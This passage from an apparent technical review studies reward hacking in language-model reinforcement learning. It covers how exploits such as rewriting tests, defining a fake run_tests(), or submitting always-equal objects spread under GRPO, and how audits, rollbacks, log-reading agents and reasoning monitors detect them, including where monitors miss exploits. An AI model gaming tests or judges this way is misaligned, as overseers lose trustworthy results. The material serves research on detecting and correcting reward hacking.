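The first exploit may later be replaced. Once it fills most of each group, q approaches the exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain on it. "Thought process:" followed "{" 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in another, and had replaced it by step 300 in both. A similar replacement happened in one of the two runs with the first pair. The later patterns had started with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, below the level that any first exploit needed. In the other run with the first pair, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate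 had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the first exploit remained.

### How exploits get into the starting policy

Exposure depends on the starting rate, which Lyu and colleagues set artificially. In the main runs, exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than expected in ordinary data. The evidence that the dose causes exploitation is weaker than the forecasting results. Of the 112 combinations of run and pattern tested at each dose, exploits took hold in none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4%, and the planned test gave p = 0.056. The 12 main runs with an exploit come from only three starting policies, all versions of the same small model, and the detectors cover only the 14 known patterns.

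Fine-tuning data can also contain exploits that nobody added deliberately. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to reach a target number by combining several others with arithmetic. The model can edit both its answer file and the file containing the test, so it can earn the reward by rewriting the test to pass any answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or some 190 examples, had passed by cheating.

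When eight open models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the test. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on the o4-mini solutions before reinforcement learning. All of these started with an exploit share near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same data, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its exploit share stayed near zero throughout the run.

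The examples may also determine which exploit appears. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its exploits. A 3B model from the same family, which had found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number every time. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison suggests that the examples made the difference but can't prove it.

In a cleaner experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. All three models they tested began exploiting latest with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit share of about 80% with all three proportions, so the proportion changed only the timing for that model. With 5%, the other two models also ended with lower exploit shares, about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% with the higher proportions. The proportion of exploits seems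 to matter more than the count. Llama-3.2-3B's exploit share had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but it reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 100 exploits among 2,000.

Results from coding tasks point the same way. Lyu and colleagues, citing CATCH, a 2026 test environment with deliberate flaws, report that the timing of exploits depends on a model's initial tendency to produce them and on how hard it is to earn the reward.

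### Flaws in a graded judge

Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases show the search phase under a judge that awards points instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. Their environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One grades the answer against a list of criteria, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus.

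The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the tasks were following instructions and answering medical questions. Onset again requires both score inflation and frequent use of the feature. To date it, the researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploit had taken hold. This is the odds that a good answer shows the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does, so a value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

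| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | fixed three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy discovers a judge's bias sooner if the feature it favors tends to occur in good answers. Training reinforces good answers anyway, and the feature spreads with them. A feature of poor answers comes with low quality scores, so its reward edge in the growth laws is the bonus minus the quality that the answer loses.

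The two cases of self-praise fit this explanation well because they have the lowest odds ratios and by far the latest onsets. The evidence from the other four is weak. The researchers repeated two of the set-ups, the medical one with particular words and the one with the three-part structure, using bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. They report that the relation held at every size. But at 0.3 and 1.0, the particular words had the lower odds ratio and still took hold about 190 steps earlier than the three-part structure. When the researchers computed the odds ratios from the first 30 steps instead of 60, the particular words had the lower odds ratio and the earlier onset at all three sizes.

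The starting rate may also explain some of the differences. The two set-ups without an exploit rewarded warm closing phrases in the instruction task and the fixed structure in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to discover them, which amounts to low exposure. They did not compare starting rates across the eight set-ups, so it is hard to separate the effect of rarity from that of association with poor answers.

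Once an exploit had taken hold, it usually spread fast. With a bonus of 0.5, the particular words went from 20% to 60% prevalence in the medical task in 18 steps, a rise in the log odds of about 0.10 per step. The three-part structure took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, about 25 times slower by that measure. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the pattern. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it always produced the words but produced the structure only 66% of the time. But that success rate would reduce the expected bonus by only a third, so it can't explain a 25-fold difference by itself. Perhaps the structure also spread more slowly because it runs through the whole answer, so many separate choices have to change together instead of the single choice needed for a favoured word.

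A larger bonus made the exploit start growing sooner but had much less effect on how fast it then grew. In the medical task, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 and 1.0 moved the onset for the particular words from step 133 to 91 and 70. The climb from 20% to 60% took 29, 18 and 20 steps respectively. This is probably mostly due to GRPO's rescaling, which cancels the size of a bonus when little else varies within a group. Differences in quality cause most of the variation until the exploit becomes common, when the bonus itself causes most of it and its size largely cancels out.

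### The same exploit under different training recipes

Deng and colleagues appear to contradict the exposure result. They report that a policy that exploits more at the start can take much longer to reach onset than one that hardly exploits at first. They ran 325 training runs on programming problems, using two versions of Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem.

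Most of the runs share one exploit. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the program but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own version, and the program then earns full reward if it passes either the real tests or the model's. In a smaller set of runs, the prompt shows a few example tests, and the model can copy the expected results into its code instead of solving the problem.

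In runs that started from the same policy, changes to the recipe shifted the onset considerably (the threshold is again 50%). More outputs per problem tended to bring it forward. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Each discovery also counts for more, because a single accepted output receives an advantage of +3.75 in a group of 16 and +7.88 in a group of 64. Starting with the easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems, for which few correct programs compete with the exploit, until late in training. This fits the results on hard and easy maths problems.

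Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to forecast when exploits would start growing. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and any other output, initially estimated from samples of the starting policy. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and computes rewards relative to the group, as GRPO does. It then shifts the probabilities on all problems, including those outside the batch. They fitted the size of these shifts to ten real runs of the smaller model.

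Deng and colleagues tested SimHack on eight recipes for the larger model, each with ten real runs for comparison. On average, the median onset in the simulations differed from the real median by 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs of the same recipe, checked against the other five, was off by 23.5% by chance alone. Both averages include a recipe with a lower learning rate, for which both errors are exactly zero. This is probably because most of its runs never reached the threshold, in which case they count the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

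SimHack had less of an advantage on early onsets. Its average loss was 0.079 for the step by which a fifth of the runs had reached the threshold, against 0.083 for the five real runs, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes. Audits have the least time in these early runs. The simulator works better for choosing between recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to select four new orders of the problems, and in real training the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders.

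The exposure result and the SimHack result come from different kinds of comparison. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within one run, where all patterns share the learning rate, the problems and the competition from honest answers, so the pattern that collects rewards fastest reaches the threshold first. Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes, across which these conditions vary. If the onset step is roughly the number of rewards needed divided by the exposure, a recipe can change the number of rewards needed as much as the starting rate changes the exposure. Lyu and colleagues' data show this on a small scale. Their runs with two seeded patterns reached onset about a third sooner than the formula from the main runs predicted, even though the model, the learning rate and the type of problem were the same.

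The two groups also count different things. Exposure includes only copies that the judge accepts, while Deng and colleagues' starting rate also includes attempts that earned no reward and correct programs that came with a useless test. A correct program earns full reward anyway, so the exploit adds nothing there. A policy that solves many problems may therefore exploit often at first and still have little to gain from exploiting more. The thresholds differ too. A rise of five percentage points mostly reflects the search phase, while a share of one half also depends on the growth that follows. A direct test would calculate exposure and the average advantage for each of SimHack's starting policies. This would require step-by-step rewards and labels, which Deng and colleagues plan to release.

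## How soon random audits catch a growing exploit

In the running example, the experts audit qN = 1% × 512 = 5.12 outputs per step on average. If exploits make up a share p of the outputs, a step yields 5.12 × p catches on average. The expected total by step t is

expected catches = qN × (sum of the exploit shares at steps 1 to t)

For now, assume that the experts recognise every exploit and return every verdict at once, and that their catches don't yet change the reward.

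### The share at the first catch

Under the logistic law, the share rises by s × p(1 − p) per step. Adding up the shares along that curve gives a sum that depends only on the growth rate, the starting share and the current share:

sum of shares ≈ (1/s) × ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p))

Multiplied by qN, this gives the expected catches. They reach one when the exploit share is

p = 1 − (1 − p0) × e^(−s/(qN))

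which is roughly s/(qN) as long as that ratio is small and p0 is much smaller still. In the running example s/(qN) is 0.23/5.12, and the experts can expect their first catch at a share of 4.5%, around step 17. With a tenth of the audits (q = 0.1%), they can expect it at about 36%, around step 28.

The exploit's starting share affects when audits can be expected to catch it, but has little effect on the share it has reached by then. At an audit share of 1%, experts catch on average one of every 100 exploits the policy produces. If the exploit starts at 0.1%, the policy has produced about 100 of them after 17 steps, when the share is about 4.5%. Starting at 0.01% delays that point to 27 steps, but the share is almost the same, 4.4%. The shares are close because, while growth is nearly exponential, most of the exploits produced so far come from the last few steps, so their total depends mainly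 on the current share and the growth rate.

Slower growth helps the experts much more than rarity does. If an exploit grows at 0.04 per step, the rough estimate for the lone "{" in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the first expected catch comes when its share reaches 0.9%.

Random audits can also take longer than average to catch an exploit. The chance of no catch is e^(−expected catches), so 37% of exploits are still uncaught when the expected number of catches reaches one. The table gives the spread for three audit shares.

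| Audit share | Exploit share at one expected catch | Exploit share that 5% of exploits pass uncaught | Expected catches before the exploit reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.5% | 13% | 15 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 77 |

An exploit has practically no chance of reaching half of all outputs unseen when 1% of outputs are audited at random, but about a one-in-five chance when 0.1% are.

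These figures assume the logistic law, the hard case for audits. If the exploit instead follows the plain gradient's 1/p0 law and grows at the same speed when its share is one half, it stays near its starting share for hundreds of steps. The experts can expect their first catch around step 180, when the share has risen only from 0.1% to 0.12%, and 44 catches before the share reaches one half. Rarity protects the policy in this case because it slows the exploit far more than it slows the audits.

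In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploits earned 234 to 804 rewards before onset. Random audits of 1% of outputs would have included about two to eight of those rewarded copies, and audits of 0.1% would probably have missed them all in most runs. These estimates don't assume a growth law.

### The same problem in plant disease

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when inspectors check a fixed number of plants at regular intervals while a new disease spreads unseen. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015) propose a rule of thumb in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*. When an inspector first finds the disease, its expected prevalence is the epidemic's growth rate divided by the sampling rate. For a training run this is s/(qN), or 4.5% in the example. They found that the rule held in simulations of disease spreading across a landscape and in data from real epidemics,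 where growth is much less regular than in the formula.

*A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017) first calculates the chance that a single inspection round misses a plant disease. If a fraction p of plants is infected, n samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Multiplying these probabilities across rounds gives the chance that the epidemic is still undiscovered. When prevalence is low and growth is exponential, the prevalence at first detection follows an exponential distribution. Its standard deviation therefore equals its mean, and one epidemic in 20 exceeds three times the mean prevalence before detection.

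Viral outbreaks vary similarly in size when they are first detected. In simulations of the coronavirus's Alpha variant, *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* reports an average cluster of 159 infected people when the variant was first sampled, with a standard deviation of 158 and a 95th percentile of 476, about three times the mean. So a team that plans its audits around the average of 4.5% should also be prepared to find the exploit at 13%.

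The rule of thumb predicts too high a share when audits are very sparse. At q = 0.1%, it gives 45% instead of 36%, because it doesn't account for growth slowing as exploits fill the batch.

### When verdicts arrive late

Now suppose each verdict in the running example takes 10 steps to arrive, while training continues. At step 17, when the share is 4.5%, an expert starts checking the first exploit selected for audit, and reports it at step 27. By then the odds of an exploit have grown by a factor of e^(0.23 × 10), or about 10, and the share has reached 32%. The policy produced about 100 exploits before that audit and about 750 more while the expert was working on it.

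More audits can make up for the delay, but the audit share would have to rise from 1% to 12%. To have the first verdict by the time the exploit's share reaches 4.5%, the experts would have to sample the exploit ten steps earlier, when its share is about 0.5%. The effect of the delay depends strongly on the growth rate. At 0.04 per step, the exploit's share rises only from 0.9% to 1.3% in ten steps.

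Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, add both delay and human error to the rule of thumb:

expected prevalence at first detection = growth rate × e^(growth rate × delay) / (sensitivity × sampling rate)

Sensitivity is the chance that the inspector recognises an infected plant. In a proficiency test of 16 British plant inspectors, even the ten best recognised the disease in only 588 of 900 inspections of infected samples, or 65%. If experts recognised only 65% of exploits, the first expected catch in the running example would come at 6.8% instead of 4.5%.

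The researchers used the formula to compare inspection by eye with a portable test strip for *Phytophthora ramorum*, a disease of rhododendrons and larches. The strip can detect an infection about 3 days after it begins, compared with about 14 days for an inspector, but it costs £16 per plant instead of £10 and detects only 53% of infected samples. Surveillance with the strip would cost 1.9 times as much for the same result, because the disease grows by only 0.33% per day and detecting it 11 days earlier makes little difference. The strip would be the better choice if growth exceeded about 6% per day.

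A training team faces much the same choice between a slow expert and a fast program that misses more. At a growth rate of 0.23 per step, getting a verdict 11 steps sooner is as useful as running about twelve times as many audits, so the fast program would be much better. At 0.04 per step, it is only as useful as running about one and a half times as many, and the slow expert would be slightly better, given these costs and sensitivities.

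### Pausing and rolling back

An exploit spreads only when the trainer updates the policy's parameters, so pausing the updates stops its growth while experts continue reading. If the team in the last example pauses at step 17 until the pending verdict arrives, the share stays at 4.5% instead of rising to 32%. The pause leaves hardware idle and delays training.

If verdicts take long enough, pausing training may be the only option. If a training step took ten minutes and a verdict took a day, 144 steps would pass before the verdict arrived. In that time, even if an exploit's log-odds grew by only 0.04 per step, its odds would increase more than 300-fold.

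A pause also lets the experts read many outputs from the same policy. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* that laboratories need 149 virus samples for a 95% chance of finding a variant that causes 2% of infections. Likewise, 149 audits give a 95% chance of finding an exploit that makes up 2% of outputs, the share it reaches around step 13 in the running example. At five minutes per output, these audits would take a little over 12 hours. Without the pause, at the normal pace of 5.12 audits per step, they would take 29 steps, and by then nearly half the outputs would be exploits.

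But nobody knows the exploit's share before the first catch, so the team can't know when a pause will catch it. At step 5, with the share at 0.3%, a 95% chance of a catch would take about 950 audits. Pausing on a fixed schedule would waste some pauses, but it would also limit how far an unseen exploit could grow between them.

Once the experts have confirmed an exploit, the team can also roll back by reloading parameters saved at an earlier step. In the example with a 10-step delay, returning from step 27 to step 10 would cut the exploit share from 32% to about 1%. The run would also lose 17 steps of honest learning, but the experts' verdicts would remain because they are not stored in the policy.

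A rollback alone doesn't solve the problem, because the judge still makes the same mistake. If the reward stayed the same, the exploit would climb from 1% back to 32% in about 17 steps. But the experts now know what to look for. They can search every stored output for the pattern, which takes one line of code for something like a lone brace, and change the pattern's reward before training resumes.

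### How many catches are enough

Every judge accepts some wrong answers, so finding one in an audit doesn't prove that an exploit is spreading. The number of further examples the experts need depends on how distinctive the output is.

Suppose an expert finds a "{" that the judge accepted. The pattern might be an isolated mistake that stays at 0.1% of outputs, or it might be spreading and already appear in around 5%. A sequential likelihood-ratio test compares these two hypotheses after every new audit. The first catch doesn't count, because the expert chose the pattern after seeing it. Each later "{" multiplies the ratio by 50, because it is 50 times as probable at 5% as at 0.1%, and any other output multiplies the ratio by 0.951. If the share is constant at 0.1%, the ratio has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the experts check it and whenever they stop.

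The second catch is enough if no more than 18 audits without the pattern come before it. In the running example, the chance of this is nearly three in four, and the share is still below about 10% when it happens. An ordinary significance test doesn't provide this protection against false alarms when the experts repeat it after every step, because each repeat is another chance for one. Even with a sequential test, experts who start a new test for every odd output they find will eventually raise a false alarm.

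An exploit that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a slightly wrong answer, takes longer to confirm because the experts see only that the judge accepts more wrong answers than usual. Suppose 5% of outputs are ordinary wrong answers that the judge accepts. By step 17 the experts have checked 87 outputs and found about four such errors, give or take two, so a single exploit would not stand out. By step 24 they can expect about five exploits on top of six ordinary errors, an excess of two standard deviations. That is suggestive at best, and the exploit share has already reached 20%.

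Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, developed a method for combining a biased judge with a few expensive human audits, called PP-LUCB. It selects the best of several fixed options, such as competing customer-service chatbots, and trains no policy. The judge scores every case, and the method then decides at random, with a known probability, whether to ask a human. The estimate for each option is

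estimated quality = mean judge score + mean of (human score − judge score) / (probability of audit)

where cases without an audit contribute zero to the second mean. This is an inverse-propensity correction. If the judge gives a case 1, the human gives it 0 and the audit probability was 1%, that case contributes −100, standing in for about 100 similar cases that no human saw. Ao and colleagues prove that judge scores alone can't identify the best option when the bias differs between options. They also show that simply averaging the audited cases can mislead even with unlimited audits, because the cases that get an audit aren't typical.

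The method keeps a confidence sequence around each estimate, a range that contains the true value at all times with a stated probability, so users may stop whenever the evidence looks sufficient. In a test on 1,000 simulated sequences, ranges meant to hold in 95% of cases held in 98.8%. This extra caution makes the estimates less precise. At an audit probability of 1%, the general formula requires about 19 million outputs to estimate the judge's average overrating to within 0.1. That would take 37,000 steps in the running example, while the exploit needs 30 steps. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes the worst case and that tighter versions are possible.

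The method needs fewer audits because it concentrates them on the kinds of case where judge and human have disagreed most. In simulations, this cut the average total cost from 1,552 to 809, with each judge call costing 1 and each audit 20. A cost of 809 covers too few cases for the general formula to separate options that differ by 0.1, so these simulations presumably used tighter ranges.

PP-LUCB remains valid when verdicts arrive late. It widens the range while audits are pending, which delays the final decision by at most the longest verdict delay. The live test of this was easy because one of the two models was right on all the benchmark cases and the other on about 7%. The guarantee also requires the options to stay the same while humans review them, so it doesn't cover a policy that is still training. Saved checkpoints don't change, so PP-LUCB might suit a team that has paused training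 and needs to choose a checkpoint to return to.

### Signals that tell auditors where to look

If some signal makes exploits ten times as common among the audited outputs as in the whole batch, the first expected catch in the running example comes when exploits make up about 0.5% of the batch instead of 4.5%. The judge's verdict can also help if the judge accepts exploits more often than other outputs. At the acceptance rates from Lyu and colleagues' hard problems (21% of all outputs, 63% of braces), braces that made up 2% of all outputs would make up 6% of the accepted ones. Experts who read only accepted outputs would need 49 audits for a 95% chance of a catch, compared with 149 if they sampled from all outputs.

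Wang and colleagues built a program that reads the training log, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted bias. The agent is a language model with tools for searching and analysing data. It receives the prompts, outputs, grading criteria and total scores for each step, but not the separate clean score or the planted bonus. It usually begins by comparing early outputs with late ones. It then forms a hypothesis about the exploit from the differences, counts how often the suspected feature occurs, and narrows down the step where it began to spread. The table compares the agent's best version with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning one step at a time.

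| Task and planted bias | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Log-reading agent | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
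| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them for the three-part structure, which spread so slowly that its onset is hard to define. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. The reasoning monitor probably missed half of the exploits because a warm closing phrase looks harmless in any single output and becomes suspicious only when it keeps getting more common.

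Results like these would help a team decide what to search for and which checkpoint to roll back to. A cautious team would go back further than the estimated onset, because the agent placed four of the six onsets too late. The results are weaker evidence that the agent could raise an early alarm. It could compare early outputs with late ones because the runs had finished, so its accuracy on these logs doesn't show how soon it would notice an exploit during training. All six runs also contained an exploit, so the comparison gives no rate of false alarms.

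Researchers at EleutherAI looked for a signal that could be seen before exploits appear. They started the model's reasoning with the first few words of an exploit-related train of thought and let the model continue. They corrected the resulting exploit rate for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. To get natural-sounding openings, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning, then used the reasoning this copy produced.

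The method failed to measure rare exploits accurately. At the first checkpoint it estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The trend in the estimates was more useful. Their slope over the first two or three checkpoints separated the kinds of exploit that later exceeded 10% from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.90 at first and 1.00 one checkpoint later. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that the researchers hadn't trained on exploits. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI calls the results inconclusive.

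The reason for the low estimates matters to anyone who audits by reading a model's reasoning. Of 56 exploits found at an early checkpoint, 62.5% had no exploit-related word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning, compared with only 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. The early exploits looked accidental, and a filter for suspicious reasoning would have missed most of them when catching them is most useful.

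*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) gives an example of the same progression, from models trained on programming problems with an incomplete test program as the judge. At step 40, one model submitted an object that compares equal to anything, and in its reasoning treated this as a valid solution. By step 140, it submitted the same trick with the comment that this was "not solving the problem" but that the tests would accept it.

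At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues also showed the policy a finished program and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what the tests failed to check. Two other language models graded the answers. The grades rose before exploits became frequent, and checkpoints with high grades but few exploits were followed by checkpoints with many. This signal needs no expert and doesn't depend on what the model writes while solving a problem. But it shows only that the policy can describe a weakness in the judge, so an expert still has to check whether the policy has begun to exploit that weakness.

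Any of these signals can miss a particular exploit, and experts who use only that signal to choose cases would then never see it. Ao and colleagues therefore require a minimum audit probability for every kind of case, including those where the judge seems reliable. If a team reserves a fifth of its audits for random checks, about one per step in the running example, an exploit that no signal picks up would reach a share of about 20% at the first expected catch.

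## How much penalty the audits must deliver

At an audit share of 1%, experts catch about one exploit in 100, so a single penalty has to outweigh 99 rewards.

### The break-even audit share

Suppose exploits earn a reward a from the judge, the policy's other outputs earn m on average, and a caught exploit gets c. If experts audit a random share q of all outputs, an exploit earns on average

(1 − q)a + qc = a − q(a − c)

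The exploit loses ground when this average is below m, which means

q(a − c) > a − m

The right-hand side is the reward edge Δ that exploits have without audits, and the left-hand side is how much audits reduce that edge on average. The break-even audit share is therefore (a − m) / (a − c).

Suppose a judge gives exploits a reward of 1 and other outputs 0.2 on average. If caught exploits get a reward of c = 0, experts have to audit more than 80% of all outputs to make exploits earn less on average than other outputs. With c = −1, they have to audit more than 40%. If they audit 1%, c has to be below −79. The table also covers prompts on which other outputs earn less or more.

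| Correction value c | Break-even share, m = 0 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| −1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| −9 | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| −79 | 1.25% | 1% | 0.5% |

The m = 0 column describes prompts so hard that honest attempts almost always fail. On these prompts, even with a full audit, c = 0 can only stop the exploit from growing, as with the lone brace in a group of eight.

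Audits below the break-even share still slow the exploit, because under the logistic law its growth rate is proportional to the remaining edge. In the running example, a 1% audit share with c = 0 reduces the edge from 0.8 to 0.79, and the exploit reaches half of all outputs after 30.4 steps instead of 30. With c = −39, the edge halves from 0.8 to 0.4 and the time doubles to 60 steps.

Auditing only accepted outputs catches exploits more often, so it also reduces the penalty needed. If the judge's scores are 0 or 1 and m = 0.2, the judge accepts a fifth of non-exploit outputs. While exploits are rare, 5.12 audits per step then cover 5% of the accepted outputs, and a c below about −15 is enough. But as the exploit spreads, the number of accepted outputs grows. When the exploit makes up half of all outputs, the same 5.12 audits cover only 1.7% of the accepted ones, and c has to be below −47.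 A team that sets c = −20 would therefore push the exploit back only while its share of all outputs is below about 8%.

### When experts make mistakes

Let T be the chance that an expert recognises an exploit, and F the chance that an expert mistakes another output for an exploit and gives it c. Errors of the first kind weaken the penalty on exploits, and errors of the second kind lower the average reward of everything else. The condition becomes

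q [T(a − c) − F(m − c)] > a − m

The ten best plant inspectors in the British proficiency test had a T of 65%. If experts judging model outputs matched that T, with an F of 10%, the break-even share at c = −1 would rise from 40% to 68%. At an audit share of 1%, c would have to be below −144 instead of −79. With c = 0, even a full audit would not reach break-even.

When the penalty is large, the result depends mainly on T − F, much as learning from a judge with random errors depends on J. If F equals T, no penalty can make the exploit shrink, and if F is larger than T, a heavier penalty makes it grow faster.

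Early in a run, even a small F causes trouble because nearly all the outputs the experts read are ordinary. With F = 1% and T = 65%, the 87 audits up to step 17 of the running example would produce an average of 0.87 false alarms and only 0.65 catches. The first large penalty in a run would then be more likely to hit an ordinary output than an exploit. A second expert could read every flagged output with little extra work, since flags are rare at this stage. If a penalty required both experts to flag the output, and they erred independently, F would fall to 0.01%, but T would fall to 42%.

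Independence is a strong assumption. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that several earlier analyses of noisy judges also make it. Experts with the same training may all overlook the same version of an exploit. T is zero for that version, so it receives no penalty, and penalties on the more obvious versions remove its competition. Li and colleagues assume that the strong verifier makes no such errors, and warn that one with blind spots would push the policy toward those blind spots.

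A team that knows both error rates can correct for them on average. It codes the expert's label as 1 for "exploit" and 0 for anything else, then replaces it with (label − F) / (T − F). With T = 65% and F = 10%, a flagged output counts as 1.64 exploits and an unflagged one as −0.18. The closer the two rates are, the larger these numbers become and the noisier the training. Gupta and Joshi report the same weakness in corrections for a judge's errors. A simpler correction they describe, which uses only one error rate, failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though the experimenters supplied the true rates. Nobody has tested either correction on wrong acceptances that a policy can exploit.

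### The inverse-propensity correction

The inverse-propensity correction that Ao and colleagues use to estimate quality can also set the penalty. *Taming the Monster* (2014), a paper on learning which of several actions to choose, applies the same method to rewards. Here the trainer divides the difference between the judge's score and the true reward by the audit share. If r is the reward a perfect judge would give the exploit, a caught exploit gets

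c = a − (a − r) / q

Substituting this into the average reward of an exploit gives

(1 − q)a + qc = a − (a − r) = r

so exploits earn their true reward on average at any audit share above zero. With a = 1, r = 0 and q = 1%, a caught exploit gets −99, which is below the −79 that break-even requires. With q = 0.1% it gets −999.

The exploit therefore shrinks on average whenever its true reward, r, is below m. On very hard prompts, r and m may both be zero, in which case a team that wants the exploit to shrink has to aim to give it an average reward below r.

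Li and colleagues prove a more general result for a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean. For each exploit, the average update depends on the audit only through q(a − c), the same product as in the break-even condition. The proof uses the fact that the penalty, the group mean and the sum over outputs all enter the update linearly, so the audit affects the average update only through the average penalty. So auditing 80% of outputs with c = 0 gives the same average update from a given policy as auditing 1% with c = −79. The average update is also the same whether experts audit single outputs or whole groups.

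### The average over many runs and the path of one

The two designs behave very differently in a single run. With the inverse-propensity correction at 1% audits, an uncaught exploit earns 0.8 more than the 0.2 that other outputs earn, and a caught one earns 99.2 less. If the experts catch exactly one of 100 exploits, these differences add up to −20, as intended. But there is a 37% chance that they catch none, which gives +80, and an 18% chance that they catch two, which gives −120.

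The difference per exploit averages −0.2, with a standard deviation of about 10. The policy would have to produce about 2,500 exploits before the standard error of that average fell to 0.2. In the running example, without corrections, it produces only about 1,500 before exploits make up half of all outputs.

In the first 10 steps of the example, the average hides what happens in most runs. In 82% of runs the experts catch nothing in that time, so the correction has no effect and the exploit share rises tenfold to 1%, just as it would without audits. In the other 18%, the policy receives a reward of −99 while it still produces very few exploits. If the trainer scales each sample's effect as the logistic law requires, one such penalty divides the odds of an exploit by 300 or more, which practically eliminates the exploit.

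Averaged over all runs, the log odds fall by about 0.6 in these 10 steps, in line with the break-even condition, but the average exploit share rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%. However large the penalty, a catch can at most eliminate the exploit from the run in which it happens, and it has no effect on runs without a catch. The condition guarantees only the direction of the average update at a given policy, not that the exploit share falls over the following steps, either on average or in any particular run.

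In a typical run, the share of exploits starts to fall only when catches become frequent. At a share of 4.5%, where the first catch is expected, experts catch an exploit about every four steps. A batch then contains 23 exploits, so the penalty is spread over more of them than before, and each catch undoes about five steps of growth. In most runs, catches now undo slightly more growth than occurs between them, though the share can still swing widely. A larger penalty hardly brings this point forward, because the share grows until then for lack of catches. Auditing more outputs, or choosing better which ones to audit, does bring it forward.

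### How clipping blunts a rare penalty

Most trainers limit the length of the gradient, the vector that determines how each parameter changes:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, limit / length of the gradient)

*Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise via Accelerated Gradient Clipping* (2020) illustrates why gradients are clipped. Without a limit, one oversized gradient can move the parameters far from a solution they had nearly reached. A reward of −99 can easily produce such a gradient, so clipping removes much of the large update that the inverse-propensity correction relies on.

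At an audit share of 1%, the penalty for a caught exploit must discourage exploiting more than 99 times as strongly as the reward for an uncaught one encourages it. If clipping reduces this ratio to 10, 99 rewards and one penalty still favour the exploit by 89 times the effect of a single reward. Lowering c further makes no difference, because clipping cuts the larger penalty to the same size. With 10% audits, the ratio has to be more than 9, which a limit of 10 would allow.

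In practice, clipping applies to the whole batch, so a catch also reduces how much the model learns about good answers from that step. In the extreme case where clipping makes every step equally long and only the exploit affects the gradient, the exploit shrinks only when more than half of all steps contain a catch. With 5.12 audits per step, this requires an exploit share of about 13.5%. Real training probably needs a lower share, because only part of the update reinforces the exploit in steps without a catch, while a large penalty dominates the update in steps with one.

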